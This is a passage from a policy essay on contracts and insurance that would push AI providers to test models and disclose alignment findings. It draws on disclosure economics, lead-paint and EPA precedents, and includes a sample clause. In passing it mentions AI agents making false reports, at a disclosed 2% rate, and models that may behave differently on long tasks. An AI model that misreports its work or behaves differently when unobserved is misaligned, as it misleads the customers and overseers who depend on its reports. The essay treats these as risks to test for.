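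If an insurer of this kind cut a $50,000 premium by 10% for customers that could supply an alignment report, 1,000 such customers would save a total of $5 million a year. They would then have good reason to ask the provider for the report. But there is little public evidence so far that underwriters ask about alignment findings or would know how to price them.

Large public buyers offer another way to spread the cost of disclosure, because a provider that has written a document for the US government can give the same document to an insurer for almost nothing. But a public buyer's influence has limits. Baker Botts argued that the March draft's intellectual property terms might make the federal market uneconomic for AI companies that earn only a small part of their revenue there. If the leading providers left, agencies would have to buy from less capable ones. A request for existing test results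 is much less likely to drive a provider away than a claim to own its improvements.

### Whether a duty could make providers test less

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed that a duty to disclose can leave buyers with less information. Suppose a seller doesn't yet know its product's quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, but could find out with a test that costs 5.

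If disclosure is voluntary, a seller cannot prove that it never ran the test. Buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes the result. It receives 50 on average, or 45 after paying for the test. If the law instead requires every seller that tests to publish its result, silence means that the seller did not test. Buyers will pay 50 for an untested product, so the seller saves 5 by not testing.

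A duty to disclose only known problems can discourage people from looking for them. In the United States, the seller of a house built before 1978 must disclose any lead paint they know about but does not have to check for it, so a cautious seller may prefer not to find out. BSA warned of a related effect when it opposed a duty to disclose whether a contractor had changed its model to comply with foreign law. It expected a "chilling effect on proactive investment", because companies often adopt a safeguard for several reasons. BSA offered no evidence of how large the effect would be.

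AI providers have stronger reasons to test than the seller in this example. They need to know how a model fails in order to improve it, and a provider whose agent keeps making false reports will eventually lose customers. A duty to disclose is therefore unlikely to stop routine testing. It is a greater threat to exploratory work, such as a researcher testing whether a model behaves differently on very long tasks. That work has no deadline or obvious customer, and a manager can cancel it without anyone outside the company noticing.

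A contract can reduce the danger by requiring tests as well as disclosure. The notice clause already lets the provider report a later finding without admitting a breach, and the insurer could add this term:

> The Provider shall test each model version for the behaviours in Schedule A, using at least the number of trials stated there, and report every result. It shall mark any behaviour it did not test for as "not tested". The Customer may respond to a reported result by refusing the version, suspending use or ending the agreement. The Customer may claim damages under this clause only for a result that the Provider withheld, misstated or reported late.

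Requiring a minimum number of trials removes the advantage of testing less. If Schedule A asks for 1,000 long tasks, a provider with 30 clean trials has not met the requirement. The provider can honestly and easily mark a behaviour "not tested", but a buyer will notice if the same entry appears in every report.

The limit on damages makes a reported fault cheaper for the provider than a hidden one. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency used a similar approach with chemical companies, which had a legal duty to report evidence of substantial risks. It offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their own files and handed over what they should already have reported. The cap helped to bring in more than 10,000 studies and reports, and many of the companies had evidently been breaking the rule for years.

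If the provider discloses a 2% rate of false reports and the insurer deploys the agent anyway, the insurer would bear the losses rather than the provider. That is a reasonable exchange if the insurer can use the disclosure to add precautions.

A schedule of required tests cannot include behaviours that nobody has thought of yet, and a provider might run only the tests it lists. To encourage wider searches, the insurer could let the provider replace up to a fifth of the scheduled trials with exploratory trials of its own choice, if it describes them and reports the results. The provider's researchers would then have some time for open-ended work that a manager could not cancel to save money.
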